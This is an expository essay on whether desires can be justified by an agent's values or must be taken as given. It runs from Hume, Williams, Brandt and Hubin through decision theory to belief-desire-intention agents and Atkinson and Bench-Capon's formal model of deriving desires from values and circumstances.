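# Whether desires can be justified by values or must be taken as given

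## Wanting, valuing and giving reasons

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, or about whether one was right to do what one did. Philosophers disagree about where it begins. On one view, people find themselves with desires and then reason about how to satisfy them. On the other, a person can also reason from her values and situation to a desire, and can then explain why she has it. Computer scientists who model reasoning agents face the same choice of starting point.

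In *States, Goals and Values* (2014), Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe an agent that enters a bar on a hot day and is asked what it wants. The agent might reply that it wants to increase its happiness, to quench its thirst, or to have a pint of lager. All three answers can be true at once, but they differ in how specific they are.

The agent wants happiness at nearly any time and does other things for the sake of it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon class happiness as a value, and they describe values as "persistent aims and aspirations". A value here is a persistent aim or standard that an agent subscribes to, such as safety or friendship. Slaking thirst is narrower, because the agent is thirsty now and wants that to stop. It is a goal, which is a condition that an agent wants to make true, make false, keep true or keep false. The pint of lager is the object of a specific desire. It is one way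 of reaching the goal, and the agent has picked it over water or juice.

The links between these levels are loose. Lager slakes thirst, but people also drink it for pleasure or to get drunk. Slaking thirst makes someone in a bar happier, but in harsher conditions it may be a matter of survival, and then, as the paper notes, water may be a better choice. An onlooker therefore cannot tell which value lies behind an order for lager unless the agent explains it. The levels also differ in how long they last. The agent valued happiness before it came in from the heat and will still value it after the second pint, when it may no longer want lager.

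### What it is to want something

A person who desires tea will typically make some, feel the lack of it until she does, find her thoughts drifting back to it and judge that tea is a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes theories that each treat one of these effects as essential to desire. According to the most widely held theory, to desire a state of affairs or an action is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about.

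The philosopher Dennis Stampe challenged this account by imagining a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who becomes disposed to serve that way out of nerves. He has the disposition but does not want to double-fault. Still, a thin account of desire has one advantage over some of its rivals, which hold that to desire a thing is to believe it good, or for it to appear good. Anyone who starts from one of those rivals builds something like a reason into every desire, and so has already partly answered the question of whether desires can have reasons behind them.

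Many desires depend on other desires. The agent in the bar wants lager because it wants to be rid of its thirst. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else wanted. Someone can want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. A desire can also depend on another without being a desire for a means. Suppose someone wants to be civil and therefore wants not to shout at the drunk under her window. Keeping quiet is a way of being civil, not a means to it.

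Few dispute that people reason their way to desires of these dependent kinds. If someone wants her thirst gone and comes to believe that a pint would do it, she will come to want the pint, so far as she is rational. She will want it more strongly the more she wants relief and the more useful the pint seems. The disagreement is about what these desires ultimately depend on.

A given desire is one that practical reasoning starts from and does not assess. A derived desire follows from the agent's values together with their present circumstances. The contrast resembles the one that the philosopher Thomas Nagel drew in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) between unmotivated and motivated desires. *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden's critical paper on that book, describes motivated desires as those people arrive at by deliberating, and unmotivated desires as those they start deliberating from. Pigden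 adds that the starting point of one deliberation may be the end point of another. In his example, a man choosing a film starts from his wish for a good time tonight, but he may have reached that wish by asking himself how to shake off several days of gloom. So a desire can be given for one piece of reasoning without being given for all reasoning. There is a deeper issue only if some desires are never the conclusion of any reasoning, and ultimate desires are the obvious candidates.

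### Explaining a desire and justifying it

"Why do you want that?" can call for two sorts of answer. The agent in the bar might explain its desire by mentioning the heat, the salted peanuts and the advertisement over the door. Or it might try to justify the desire by mentioning something in favour of having the lager.

Philosophers make a matching distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason counts in favour of an action or attitude, while a motivating reason is one for which an agent in fact acts or wants something. One consideration can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce childhood obesity may be both a good reason for it and her reason for introducing it. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because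 it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit motivates her but does not count in favour of her imposing the tax as a minister.

In Shakespeare's Othello, Iago persuades Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Her supposed infidelity is his reason for killing her and, as the encyclopedia points out, his reason for wanting to kill her. Even if infidelity could count in favour of murder, it could not do so here, because Desdemona is innocent. The fact that Othello believed she was unfaithful, rather than any actual infidelity, explains the killing. An observer could understand his desire completely, including Iago's part in producing it, and still find no reason in its favour.

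A coming election can be a reason to register to vote and also a reason to fear that things will get worse, and it seems to support the fear in the same way it supports registering. If facts can favour a feeling, they can presumably also be normative reasons for desires, though it may sound odd to speak of such reasons for desires as well as for actions.

Such support need not be decisive. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even when the embarrassment it would cause is a better reason to keep quiet. Writers on the computational study of argument use "justify" in a similarly modest way. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, treat practical reasoning as "presumptive justification" of a course of action, to which they attach a set of critical questions. The justification stands unless someone successfully challenges it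 with one of those questions. Saying that an agent's values justify a desire therefore means that there is some reason for the desire, not that it is the right one to have, all things considered.

The phrase "justified desire" can also mean a desire that justifies an action. Drai (2013), in *The Normative Significance of Desires*, begins from the everyday remark that a desire not to get wet both motivates someone to take an umbrella and justifies taking it. Kriegel (2013), in *Justifying Desires*, stipulates a similar meaning, on which a desire is justified when it gives its owner a reason to act. The dispute about whether desires must be taken as given concerns a separate question, which is whether there are reasons for the desire itself, such as a reason to mind getting wet.

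### Two senses of "value"

The word "value" is ambiguous too. An agent's values are the aims and standards it subscribes to. But the value of a thing can also mean what is good about it, whether or not anyone values it. "Worth" is a convenient name for this second sense. If a stamp collector prizes rarity above everything else, then rarity is one of her values, but one can still wonder whether there is anything good about owning a rare stamp.

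Two literatures call themselves "value-based" but use "value" in different senses. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat values as the social purposes that an agent's beliefs and actions promote, and they allow different audiences to rank those purposes differently. Values in this sense are what somebody subscribes to. In philosophy, a value-based theory of reasons is about worth, and holds that reasons for action and desire come from what is good about their objects. The rival desire-based theory holds that all reasons for action come from the agent's desires, either those it actually has or those it would have if it were informed. A computer scientist can build agents that reason from values and remain neutral between these theories, because giving an agent a list of values does not imply that the items on the list have worth.

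### Two claims about derived desires

Once values are distinguished from worth, the thesis that values can justify desires contains two claims. The derivation claim is that an agent's desires can follow from its values together with its circumstances. The justification claim is that such a derivation shows something that counts in favour of the desire.

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's formal model, an agent wants to make a change because it promotes one of the agent's values, meaning that moving from the present state to the new one serves that value. They wrote in 2014 that such desires can be justified by pointing to the values promoted, and are no longer "unchallengeable givens". In that paper they described replacing desires with values. In the later journal version, *States, goals and values* (2016), they say instead that values justify desires, but add that "something must be taken as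 given" and choose to begin from values. They think values can themselves be justified, but that this needs further machinery, which they leave outside the paper's scope.

With that qualification, one could accept the derivation claim in full and still doubt the justification claim, as Othello's case shows. He wants to defend his honour, and he believes that honour demands Desdemona's death because of what he thinks she has done. If honour is one of his values, his desire to kill her follows from that value and the circumstances as he sees them. In the play he is wrong about the circumstances, so the derivation has an obvious flaw. If Iago had been telling the truth, the derivation would contain no factual mistake, but it would still be an open question whether anything at all favoured Othello's desire. The answer would depend on whether honour of that kind has worth, or on whether simply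 holding a value is enough to support the desires that follow from it.

This is easy to miss in the bar example because hardly anyone doubts that happiness is worth having. The agent values happiness and happiness is also worth valuing, so a listener can accept the agent's answer without noticing which of these two facts she relied on.

Desires might also be justified by something other than the agent's values. If a thing's worth gives people reason to want it, then someone may have good reason to want it even if none of her values would lead her to. A philosopher who holds this view can agree that desires can be justified but deny that values, in the sense of what agents subscribe to, justify them.

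The bar also doesn't settle whether a value is anything more than a desire. Someone could say that the agent has an ultimate desire for happiness and that its other desires are for ways of getting it. Persistence alone doesn't distinguish values from desires, because a person can want new skates for months without our calling skates one of her values.

### What "given" can mean

The opposing view is that practical reasoning must take desires, or at least ultimate desires, as given. Its best-known source is the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his tradition, beliefs may guide people in getting what they want but cannot determine what they should want for its own sake. The belief-desire-intention model, a common design for artificial agents, treats desires similarly. The designer supplies the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent forms intentions by committing itself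 to some of those desires according to its circumstances.

"Given" can mean several things here, and a person who accepts one of them need not accept the others.

"Given" can mean unexplained, but few desires, if any, are given in this sense. Nagel compared unmotivated desires to appetites and emotions, which can simply assail a person. Wiest notes in a student essay on motivation that even these have explanations, since someone is hungry because she has not eaten. Ultimate desires have histories too. The Stanford entry on desire reports one theory, from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, that a small child comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake because her presence so often comes just before a full stomach and a dry bottom. On this theory, the desire has an explanation, but the child does not reason its way to it.

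A desire might instead be immune to criticism. Kriegel mentions a thought that leads in this direction, that desires are in a sense brute psychological events, neither justified nor unjustified in themselves. Someone with a headache can regret it and take something for it, but it would be a mistake to tell her that she has no good grounds for it. If desires were like headaches, nothing could count for or against them.

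Finally, a desire might need no justification. In the theory of knowledge, foundationalists think that certain beliefs, perhaps those about what one is now perceiving, need no support from other beliefs and can support the rest. Gilbert Harman extended a similar standing to every belief, arguing that people are justified in believing what they already believe unless they have some special reason to stop. Kriegel explores the same idea for desires, though he calls the exercise mostly exploratory and says he has limited confidence in its conclusion. On this view, a desire can be taken as given and still be open to criticism, because it needs no defence at the outset but a good enough objection can defeat it.

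Of these meanings, immunity to criticism best fits the phrase "unchallengeable givens". If an agent's desire for lager follows from a value and a circumstance, a sceptical friend can challenge the derivation by asking whether the agent is really thirsty, or whether lager will make it any happier. Someone who thinks that desires need no justification can welcome these questions. He claims only that an agent who wants the lager but can offer no derivation is not at fault merely for lacking one.

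## The case for taking desires as given

The best-known argument for taking desires as given comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40, Book 2, Part 3, Section 3). Hume thought that reason and passion do not compete for control of a person, although earlier philosophers had often said they do and had praised people who let reason win. He argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and so cannot hold back a passion that does. He then argued more briefly that a passion cannot conflict with reason at all.

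Hume used "passion" for much more than strong feeling. In *Of the will and direct passions*, available at Hume Texts Online, he lists desire and aversion among the passions, along with grief, joy, hope and fear. The argument therefore covers ordinary desires, such as wanting a pint of lager.

### Hume's argument

Hume starts from the premise that only something that represents the world can conflict with reason. He takes reason here to be the discovery of what is true or false, so a thing conflicts with reason when it is an inaccurate copy of what it represents, such as the belief that an empty glass is full. He then claims that a passion represents nothing. He calls it an "original existence" and says that when he is angry, he refers to nothing beyond himself, any more than when he is thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. He concludes that a passion cannot itself be contrary to reason.

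Hume accepts that, on his view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer what one admits is worse for oneself.

Hume allows people to call a desire unreasonable in two cases. A passion may depend on a false belief that something exists, or a person may choose means that will not achieve her end because she is mistaken about causes and effects. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of wanting to wear a garlic necklace because one believes in vampires. Hume's example is a fruit that he longs for because he thinks it delicious. Once someone convinces him that it isn't, the longing stops. Hume insists that even in these cases the fault strictly lies in the judgement, not the passion. Hubin adds that this kind of criticism applies only to desires that depend on other desires. A person who wants safety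 for its own sake is not making a mistake that learning the truth about vampires would correct.

Both premises are open to objection. Being five feet tall is not about anything, whereas a desire for lager is plainly about lager. *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002), an article in the journal *Hume Studies*, disputes the common reading on which Hume's passions contain no ideas of their objects. Hume never actually says that they contain none. He says only that a passion has no representative quality "which renders it a copy" of something else. That leaves room for a more plausible premise, that a desire can concern lager without being a report on how things stand with lager. (Some philosophers hold that a desire does represent its object, as good, and so can be in error after all.)

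The premise that only representations can conflict with reason is harder to defend. Derek Parfit, a leading critic of Hume's view, objected that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. Hubin considers a reply for Hume, that an action is irrational only when the agent's beliefs about its effects are irrational, and shows why it fails. Suppose a gambler knows that each spin of a wheel is independent of the last and cares only about winning as much as he can, but still bets as though a run of reds made black more likely. His bet is irrational even though his beliefs are not. Since a bet represents nothing, something can conflict with reason without being a representation.

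So Hume's argument fails as he stated it. Hubin thinks its conclusion may still be right, because the gambler's bet is bad only by the standard of what the gambler wants. Criticising an ultimate desire requires a different kind of standard.

### Direction of fit

Modern defenders of Hume often replace his talk of copies with the idea of direction of fit. A belief should change if it doesn't fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world is changed to fit it. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his record. But if "butter" is on the shopper's own list, the shopper has bought the wrong thing, and it would be foolish to fix the mistake by crossing out the word.

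The philosopher Michael Smith made this more exact in 1987 by describing what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that a glass is full tends to disappear when the person sees that it is empty, while a desire for a full glass tends to remain and disposes the person to fill it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, Humeans use this contrast to argue that a belief can be criticized for not fitting the world, but a desire can't.

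This is a better argument than the one about copies, since it allows that desires have objects. But it shows only that desires can't be false in the way beliefs can. A shopping list can be a poor one even though nothing in the basket could make it inaccurate, for example if it is full of butter and the household can't eat dairy. A Humean will answer that the list is poor only because the household wants to stay well. But we can then ask whether the desire to stay well can itself be justified.

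Treating desires as nothing more than dispositions to change the world also creates a problem. Humeans usually claim that desires give people reasons to act. In the doctoral dissertation *Reasons for Action*, Esterhazy (2013) argues that this thin account, on which a desire need not involve seeing anything good in its object, cannot support that claim. Stampe's nervous tennis player is disposed to serve a double fault, but that disposition gives him no reason to serve one. Someone who accepts the thin account therefore has to explain why a desire gives a person a reason to act when the tennis player's disposition does not.

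### Where the questions stop

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy. If we ask why he wants health, he says sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, Hume thought the man could not possibly have an answer.

The example suggests a regress argument for taking some desires as given. If a person can justify a desire only by citing another desire that it serves, then a series of justifications must go on forever, return to where it started, or stop at a desire the person cannot justify. Nobody has an endless supply of desires to cite, and a circle of desires seems to justify none of them. So the series stops at something the person just wants.

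The argument shows that not every desire can be for the sake of something else. The further conclusion that the last desire lacks a justification depends on the opening supposition that only desires can justify desires. A critic can reject that supposition by saying that the series stops at something worth wanting. Hume's man, for instance, might say that pain is bad.

Hubin takes the Humean side. He calls a desire "basic" if no other desire, together with the agent's beliefs, currently motivates it. A basic desire may still have grown out of other desires, as a small child's wish for its mother's presence may have. Hubin says we can examine the causes, content and consequences of a basic desire, but not the reasons for it, because there are none. In his view, this is as true of the wish to avoid pain as of the oddest whim, though we find the wish to avoid pain easier to understand because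 nearly everyone shares it and biology and psychology explain why.

### Could a desire be irrational in itself?

Hubin counts a desire as intrinsically irrational only if its irrationality depends on nothing outside the desire, so that it would be irrational for anyone to have it, whatever else they believed or wanted. Suppose that someone wants to watch the late show every night and this keeps her from things she cares about more. She may have good reason to get rid of the desire, but that reason depends on her other aims, so it doesn't show that the desire is intrinsically irrational. Hubin sets aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, such as the desire to prove a theorem that has no proof.

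His main question is whether a basic desire that one could satisfy might be irrational in a way that prevents it from making action on it rational. He calls such a desire "rationally impotent" and says there are none. He leaves open whether irrationality could weaken a desire's power to give reasons without removing that power.

Hubin reaches this answer by examining proposals for criticising basic desires and rejecting each one. A recurring problem is that the critic must appeal to a standard outside the agent's desires. But Hubin points out that for any set of desires, one can easily construct a standard that condemns it and, if the set is consistent, another that approves of it. The critic therefore has to show that reason requires everyone to accept her standard, and Hubin thinks nobody has done so. Parfit, whom Hubin discusses at length, thought it plain that some concerns are irrational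 whatever else a person wants.

Hubin admits that he hasn't proved that irrational basic desires are impossible. He finds the Humean view plausible enough that its critics must produce a theory on which such desires exist, and he finds the theories they had produced by 1991 unconvincing. This argument will be less convincing to readers who don't find the Humean view plausible to begin with. Much of his case rests on the judgement that a person who wants something, however pointless, has some reason to get it just because they want it.

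He also makes two concessions in his notes that matter for the dispute over values. The first is that fleeting desires that none of a person's values support may not give reasons, and that "intrinsic valuing" might be a better name for the state he has in mind. He thinks his arguments would still work with this change. If he is right, the Humean position can start from values instead of basic desires, and one can ask the same questions about values that he asks about desires. The second concession is that there might be a correct standard of what is desirable. He thinks someone whose basic desires departed from it would be mistaken but not irrational, just as a person with misleading evidence can rationally hold a false belief.

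### Desires that depend on bad information

A person can take some desires as given and still question others. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. Williams asked whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

On Hume's account, the man wants to drink this liquid because of a false belief about it. He will lose that desire when he smells the glass, but he will still want gin. If a barman poured the liquid from a gin bottle, the man has every reason to believe it is gin, and Hubin notes that a desire is not irrational merely because it is based on a false belief. When we advise the man, though, we should correct his belief. Hubin describes a "hybrid" kind of assessment, which accepts a person's own ends but corrects her beliefs.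 If a friend wants only to make money and asks about a company whose shares are about to crash, it would be perverse to advise her to buy just because she thinks the shares are good. Similarly, we should tell the man not to drink the liquid.

Williams says that the man has no reason to drink the liquid, though he thinks he has. If he drinks it, his desire and his false belief explain why. Williams builds a general account from cases like this. Each person has a "subjective motivational set", which contains desires in the ordinary sense as well as dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from this set to being motivated to do it. A desire that depends on a false belief gives her no reason.

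Williams thinks deliberation involves much more than finding means to ends. People also work out how to fit several aims into one day, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. Someone who wants entertainment may have to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. Someone who vividly imagines an outcome may start or stop wanting it. Deliberation can therefore add desires to the set and remove any single desire from it, but it must start from motivations the person already has.

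This is close to the view that people derive desires from their values. If a person's values belong to her motivational set, Williams can agree that she reasons from them to new desires. Donald Davidson, whose account of action Esterhazy discusses, likewise counted goals and values, alongside wants and urges, among the "pro attitudes" that explain what people do. The two views disagree when someone's motivations contain nothing to reason from. Williams uses a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has reason to join the army because his forebears were soldiers, though Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family are wrong to say that he has a reason to enlist if no sound deliberation from his own motivations would lead him to do so.

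Williams argued that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that it could not explain her action without some link to her motivations. Christine Korsgaard replied in 1986 that this requirement alone does not limit reasons to what a person already cares about. If deliberation by itself could bring any rational person to care about something, everyone would have a reason to pursue it, and Williams's condition would be met. Anyone who rules this out must already hold a view about how much reason can do. Esterhazy also concludes that Williams's argument does not independently support its conclusion.

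Richard Brandt's proposal in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) looks more demanding. A desire is irrational, on this view, if it would not survive what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. The wish to drink from the glass would disappear at once. The man's liking for gin might also disappear if he thought often enough about hangovers and liver disease. He may already have known these facts without thinking about them, so a desire can fail Brandt's test even if it involves no false belief.

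Hubin's main objection is that a desire might fail Brandt's test for reasons that don't discredit it. A squeamish diner might lose his appetite for tripe if he kept picturing where it comes from, but that seems to be no reason for him not to enjoy it tonight. Someone might stop wanting a life with her partner if she knew every thought he had ever had, but she will never know them. Brandt's test shows only whether a desire would survive the facts, while Hubin says what matters is whether it *should*. In the petrol case, the desire both would and should disappear, because the facts show that drinking the liquid won't give the man what he was after. Hubin can explain this using only the man's more basic desire for gin and a corrected belief about what is in the glass.

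Another of Brandt's examples is a rich man who grew up poor and still has an aversion to luxuries. Brandt thought the man could overcome it by firmly reminding himself that his situation has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have raised a dilemma. If the man avoids luxuries because he thinks they will ruin him, he has a false belief, and Hume could say so too. If he just dislikes luxuries, he may go on disliking them while knowing exactly how rich he is, and it isn't clear that he is irrational.

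Brandt also conceded that his case for having rational desires has no force for someone who doesn't care about happiness or avoiding inner conflict. His test therefore gives a person a reason to revise her desires only if she already wants at least one of these things.

In a variant of the petrol case, the man knows what is in the glass and wants to drink petrol for its own sake. Hume can find no error in this desire. Hubin must say that the man has some reason to drink, though his wish to stay alive surely gives him a stronger reason not to. The desire meets Williams's condition if it would withstand deliberation, and Brandt's only test is whether it would persist once the man vividly pictured the consequences. None of these views implies that there is anything wrong with wanting to drink petrol as such.

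### Fixed preferences

Rational choice theory, the standard account of decision in economics, starts from preferences. A preference compares two options, and on a simple view a person prefers the one she wants more. *What preferences do you want?*, a commentary from the American Institute for Economic Research, describes the neoclassical assumption that preferences are "idiosyncratic, fixed, and exogenous". Exogenous preferences come from outside the model, which does not explain them. The commentary adds that economists use this as a modelling assumption and that nobody claims it describes people accurately.

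The theory does require preferences to be consistent. They should be complete, so that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They should also be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity. Suppose she owns A and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. A dealer gives her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

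This "money pump" argument is a criticism of the three preferences taken together. The collector could escape by reversing any one of them, and the argument doesn't show which one she should reverse. Humeans may not be entitled to make even this criticism. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1993 that people can always avoid inconsistency by describing the options more finely. The collector could say that having A after turning down B is a different outcome from having A after turning down C, and that she ranks them differently. To show that she is inconsistent, a critic has to claim that it isn't rational to care about that difference, which is the kind of judgement about what she should prefer that Humeans hoped to avoid.

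People's choices can change a great deal while their preferences stay fixed. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, a function u assigns a number to each complete way the world could be, according to how much the agent wants it. The desirability of a proposition X, written U(X), is the average of u over the worlds where X is true, weighted by their probability. When the agent learns that A is true, the new desirability of X is U(A and X).

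Suppose that, for the man with the glass, worlds where he drinks gin score 10, worlds where he drinks petrol score −1,000, and worlds where he leaves the glass alone score 0. If he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the glass contains petrol, the desirability of drinking is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 8.99, so he prefers to drink. Once he learns that it is petrol, the desirability of drinking falls to −1,000 and his preference reverses. This is Hume's picture in mathematical form, since the man's new belief changes what he wants while his basic evaluations, represented by u, stay the same.

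In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that addiction, habits, fashions and the effects of marketing need involve no change of taste, and that changes in prices and incomes explain them. According to a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result. The entry questions whether information can explain every case. Children come to enjoy different things as they grow up, and it would be strange to say that only their beliefs about the activities have changed.

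David Lewis used the same mathematics to defend Hume's separation of desire from belief. Suppose that the strength of one's desire for A were one's degree of belief that A is good. Call the claim that A is good G, so that U(A) = P(G). By Jeffrey's rule, learning A does not change the desirability of A, because U(A and A) is U(A). So learning A must not change the probability of G either, whatever else one has learned. But this fails if one first learns only that at least one of A and G is true. That ordinarily makes G more probable, while the probability of G given A stays the same, so A and G are no longer independent. Lewis's result, which he published in 1988 and simplified in 1996, counts against equating strength of desire with degree of belief, but it does not show that people never come to want things because they judge them good.

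### Desires in artificial agents

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes its usual cycle. A belief revision function updates the agent's beliefs with information from its sensors and keeps them consistent. An option generation function then produces desires from those beliefs and the agent's present intentions. A filter turns the desires that look achievable into intentions, which must be consistent with one another even though desires may conflict. In most implementations, the agent then carries out plans that a programmer wrote beforehand.

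A BDI agent in a bar might register the heat and come to believe that it is thirsty. Option generation could then yield desires for lager and for water. If the agent already intends to drive home, the filter might discard the desire for lager. BDI agents can therefore gain new desires when their beliefs change, but the programmer has decided which beliefs produce which desires, and the agent can't question that rule. Agiollo and Omicini also use "desires" to cover an agent's goals, preferences and values. An architecture built on that definition has no separate values with which the agent could justify wanting the lager.

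Machine learning has so far changed this part of the design very little. Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed, 81 dealt with representing beliefs, with planning, or with both. None used machine learning to generate options. They count six works on representing desires in their text but list fifteen in their summary table, and many of these use neural networks to infer what other agents want. Two systems from 2025 use a language model to let people give an agent its desires in conversation. For future work, Agiollo and Omicini recommend using machine learning to detect conflicts between desires and to predict whether an agent can satisfy them, and Hume could accept both kinds of check.

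Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) treat desires more fully in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*. Their ontology is a formal vocabulary for recording what an agent believes, wants and intends. It includes "desire processes", in which the agent reasons from its existing mental states and can generate, modify or suppress a desire. A designer can record which beliefs motivated a desire, attach a justification to it, and query the record to find out why the agent wants something. In the bar, the entry for lager might list the agent's thirst and its belief that lager would relieve it. The ontology doesn't specify what makes a justification good, so the designer has to decide.

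## How a desire can be derived from values and circumstances

Atkinson and Bench-Capon offer one account of what an agent's justification for a desire should contain. They start from an argument scheme, a template for producing arguments. In this scheme, an agent in circumstances R should do A because A will lead to new circumstances S, which achieve goal G and promote value V. For the agent in the bar, R is being in a bar and thirsty, A is drinking a pint of lager, G is getting rid of the thirst and V is happiness. S also includes anything else the drink changes, such as how much money the agent has left.

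Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, explain that the scheme extends an older one by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. Walton's "goal" covered the state that an action brings about, the features of that state that the agent wants, and the reason it wants them (the value). Atkinson separated the three in 2005, so an agent asked why it wants a goal can cite the value. With only a goal in Walton's sense, it would have nothing further to cite.

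### States, actions and labels

The formal model uses an action-based alternating transition system, which Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek developed for describing several agents at once. It contains a finite set of states and lists the basic propositions true in each. Each agent has its own actions, and each action has preconditions that limit the states in which the agent can perform it. A joint action consists of one action from every agent. A transition function gives the state that results when the agents perform a joint action in a given state.

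Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the example of two trains, one eastbound and one westbound, whose separate tracks pass through the same narrow tunnel. Each train is either away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it, so there are nine states. Each train can move or idle, which makes four joint actions. When both are waiting and the eastbound train moves, it gets through safely if the westbound train idles, but they crash if the westbound train moves too. The result of moving therefore depends partly on what the other train does.

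The 2007 paper gave each agent a set of values and added a function δ that labels transitions between states. For states q and q′ and a value v, δ(q, q′, v) is + if going from q to q′ promotes v, − if it demotes v, and = if it does neither. In the bar example, going from thirsty to not thirsty would be labelled + for happiness.

An agent can derive desires from these labels by looking for a transition marked + and wanting to make it, but the labels do little to justify those desires. If a friend asks why getting rid of thirst would make the agent happier, the agent can only point to the plus sign. It has explained its desire for lager with a label it cannot explain. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later criticised their own system on these grounds, because two agents who disagreed about what promotes a value had different labels and neither could defend its own.

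The early system also had no adequate way to represent goals. A goal could only be a particular combination of basic propositions, so there was just one way to achieve it, although there are usually several ways to get what one wants. Agents also could not argue about whether a given state achieved the goal, because the list of true propositions already determined the answer.

Some later work still uses bare labels. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) directly labels transitions as promoting or demoting values, and leaves a transition unlabelled if it doesn't affect the agent's values. These labels may be enough for a designer to work out what an agent will choose, but they are less useful for an agent that has to defend its choice.

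### Definitions and rules

In their 2014 and 2016 papers, Atkinson and Bench-Capon replaced the labels with two sets of statements, which they call Θ (theta) and Δ (delta). Θ contains definitions. One of them is

crash ← inE ∧ inW

which means that there is a crash if the eastbound and westbound trains are both in the tunnel. Together with the facts about a state, the definitions form a small logic program. A goal holds in the state if the program can derive it, and anything that the program can't derive counts as false. A term can have more than one definition. In the bar, "refreshed" could hold if the agent has drunk lager and also if it has drunk water.

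Δ contains rules that connect goals to values. Each rule compares a goal in the current state with the same goal in the state that a transition would lead to. The rule for Safety is

affects(Safety, Current, Target, −) if crash is false in Current and true in Target

so any transition that causes a crash demotes Safety. Three more rules make a train's movement promote Progress as it comes up to the tunnel, enters it and leaves it. A final clause makes every transition neutral for a value unless another rule applies.

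To derive a desire, an agent starts from the state it believes it is in and works out which joint actions are possible there and where each would lead. It uses Θ to find which goals hold before and after each transition, and Δ to find which values the transition affects. If a transition promotes one of the agent's values, the agent has a candidate desire to reach the new state by that transition. It then considers objections to each candidate, such as harm to another value, and uses its ranking of values to choose an action. Because the agent starts from what it believes, it can derive a desire from a false belief, as Williams's man with the glass of petrol would.

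Suppose both trains are waiting and both rank Safety above Progress. Each has a reason to enter the tunnel, because entering promotes Progress, but entering also risks a crash, so both will wait indefinitely. Atkinson and Bench-Capon then change the eastbound train's rules. The tunnel is safe for the eastbound train to enter when that train is waiting and the westbound train is away, and entering promotes its Progress only when the tunnel is safe. The eastbound train therefore no longer has a reason to enter while the westbound train is waiting.

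The trains still have the same values, ranking and circumstances, but they want different things because they have different views about what counts as progress. Those views are now written down. If the westbound train knows the eastbound train's rules, it can work out that the eastbound train won't enter and that it is safe to go first.

### Four kinds of goal

Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish four kinds of goal by whether a condition holds before and after the transition.

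| Kind of goal | Condition now | Condition afterwards | Example in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | False | True | Having a full glass |
| Remedy | True | False | Being thirsty |
| Maintenance | True | True | Having a seat |
| Avoidance | False | False | Being drunk |

Fitting one of these patterns isn't enough to make a condition a goal, because the rules in Δ determine which changes matter. For example, drinking the lager may also leave a fingerprint on the glass, which the agent doesn't care about.

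Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain why giving the agent a fixed list of goals instead would work badly. An agent may want to visit New Orleans but not to live there. Once it had been there long enough, someone would have to take the goal off the list, and perhaps put it back when the agent wanted to go again. The list would also contain no reason why being in New Orleans is desirable at one time and undesirable at another.

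An agent with an achievement or remedy goal usually wants a change because it promotes a value, while an agent with a maintenance or avoidance goal more often wants to prevent a change that would demote one. For example, a waiting train wants to idle because moving might cause a crash and demote Safety. Idling does not itself promote Safety under any of the rules above. A designer can also write a rule under which keeping something as it is promotes a value, but promotion is then harder to think of as an improvement.

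### Why value attaches to changes

Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that whether reaching a state promotes a value depends on the state the agent starts from. They therefore reject the seemingly simpler approach of attaching values to states, on which an agent wants to be in whichever states it considers good. In their example, reaching $100 promotes wealth only if one had less than $100 before. Someone with $50 and someone with $150 may value wealth equally, but only the first would gain by moving to $100, so only the first can derive a desire for that change from the value.

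The derivation depends on the agent's circumstances. Once the agent in the bar is no longer thirsty, any desire for another pint must come from some goal other than relieving thirst.

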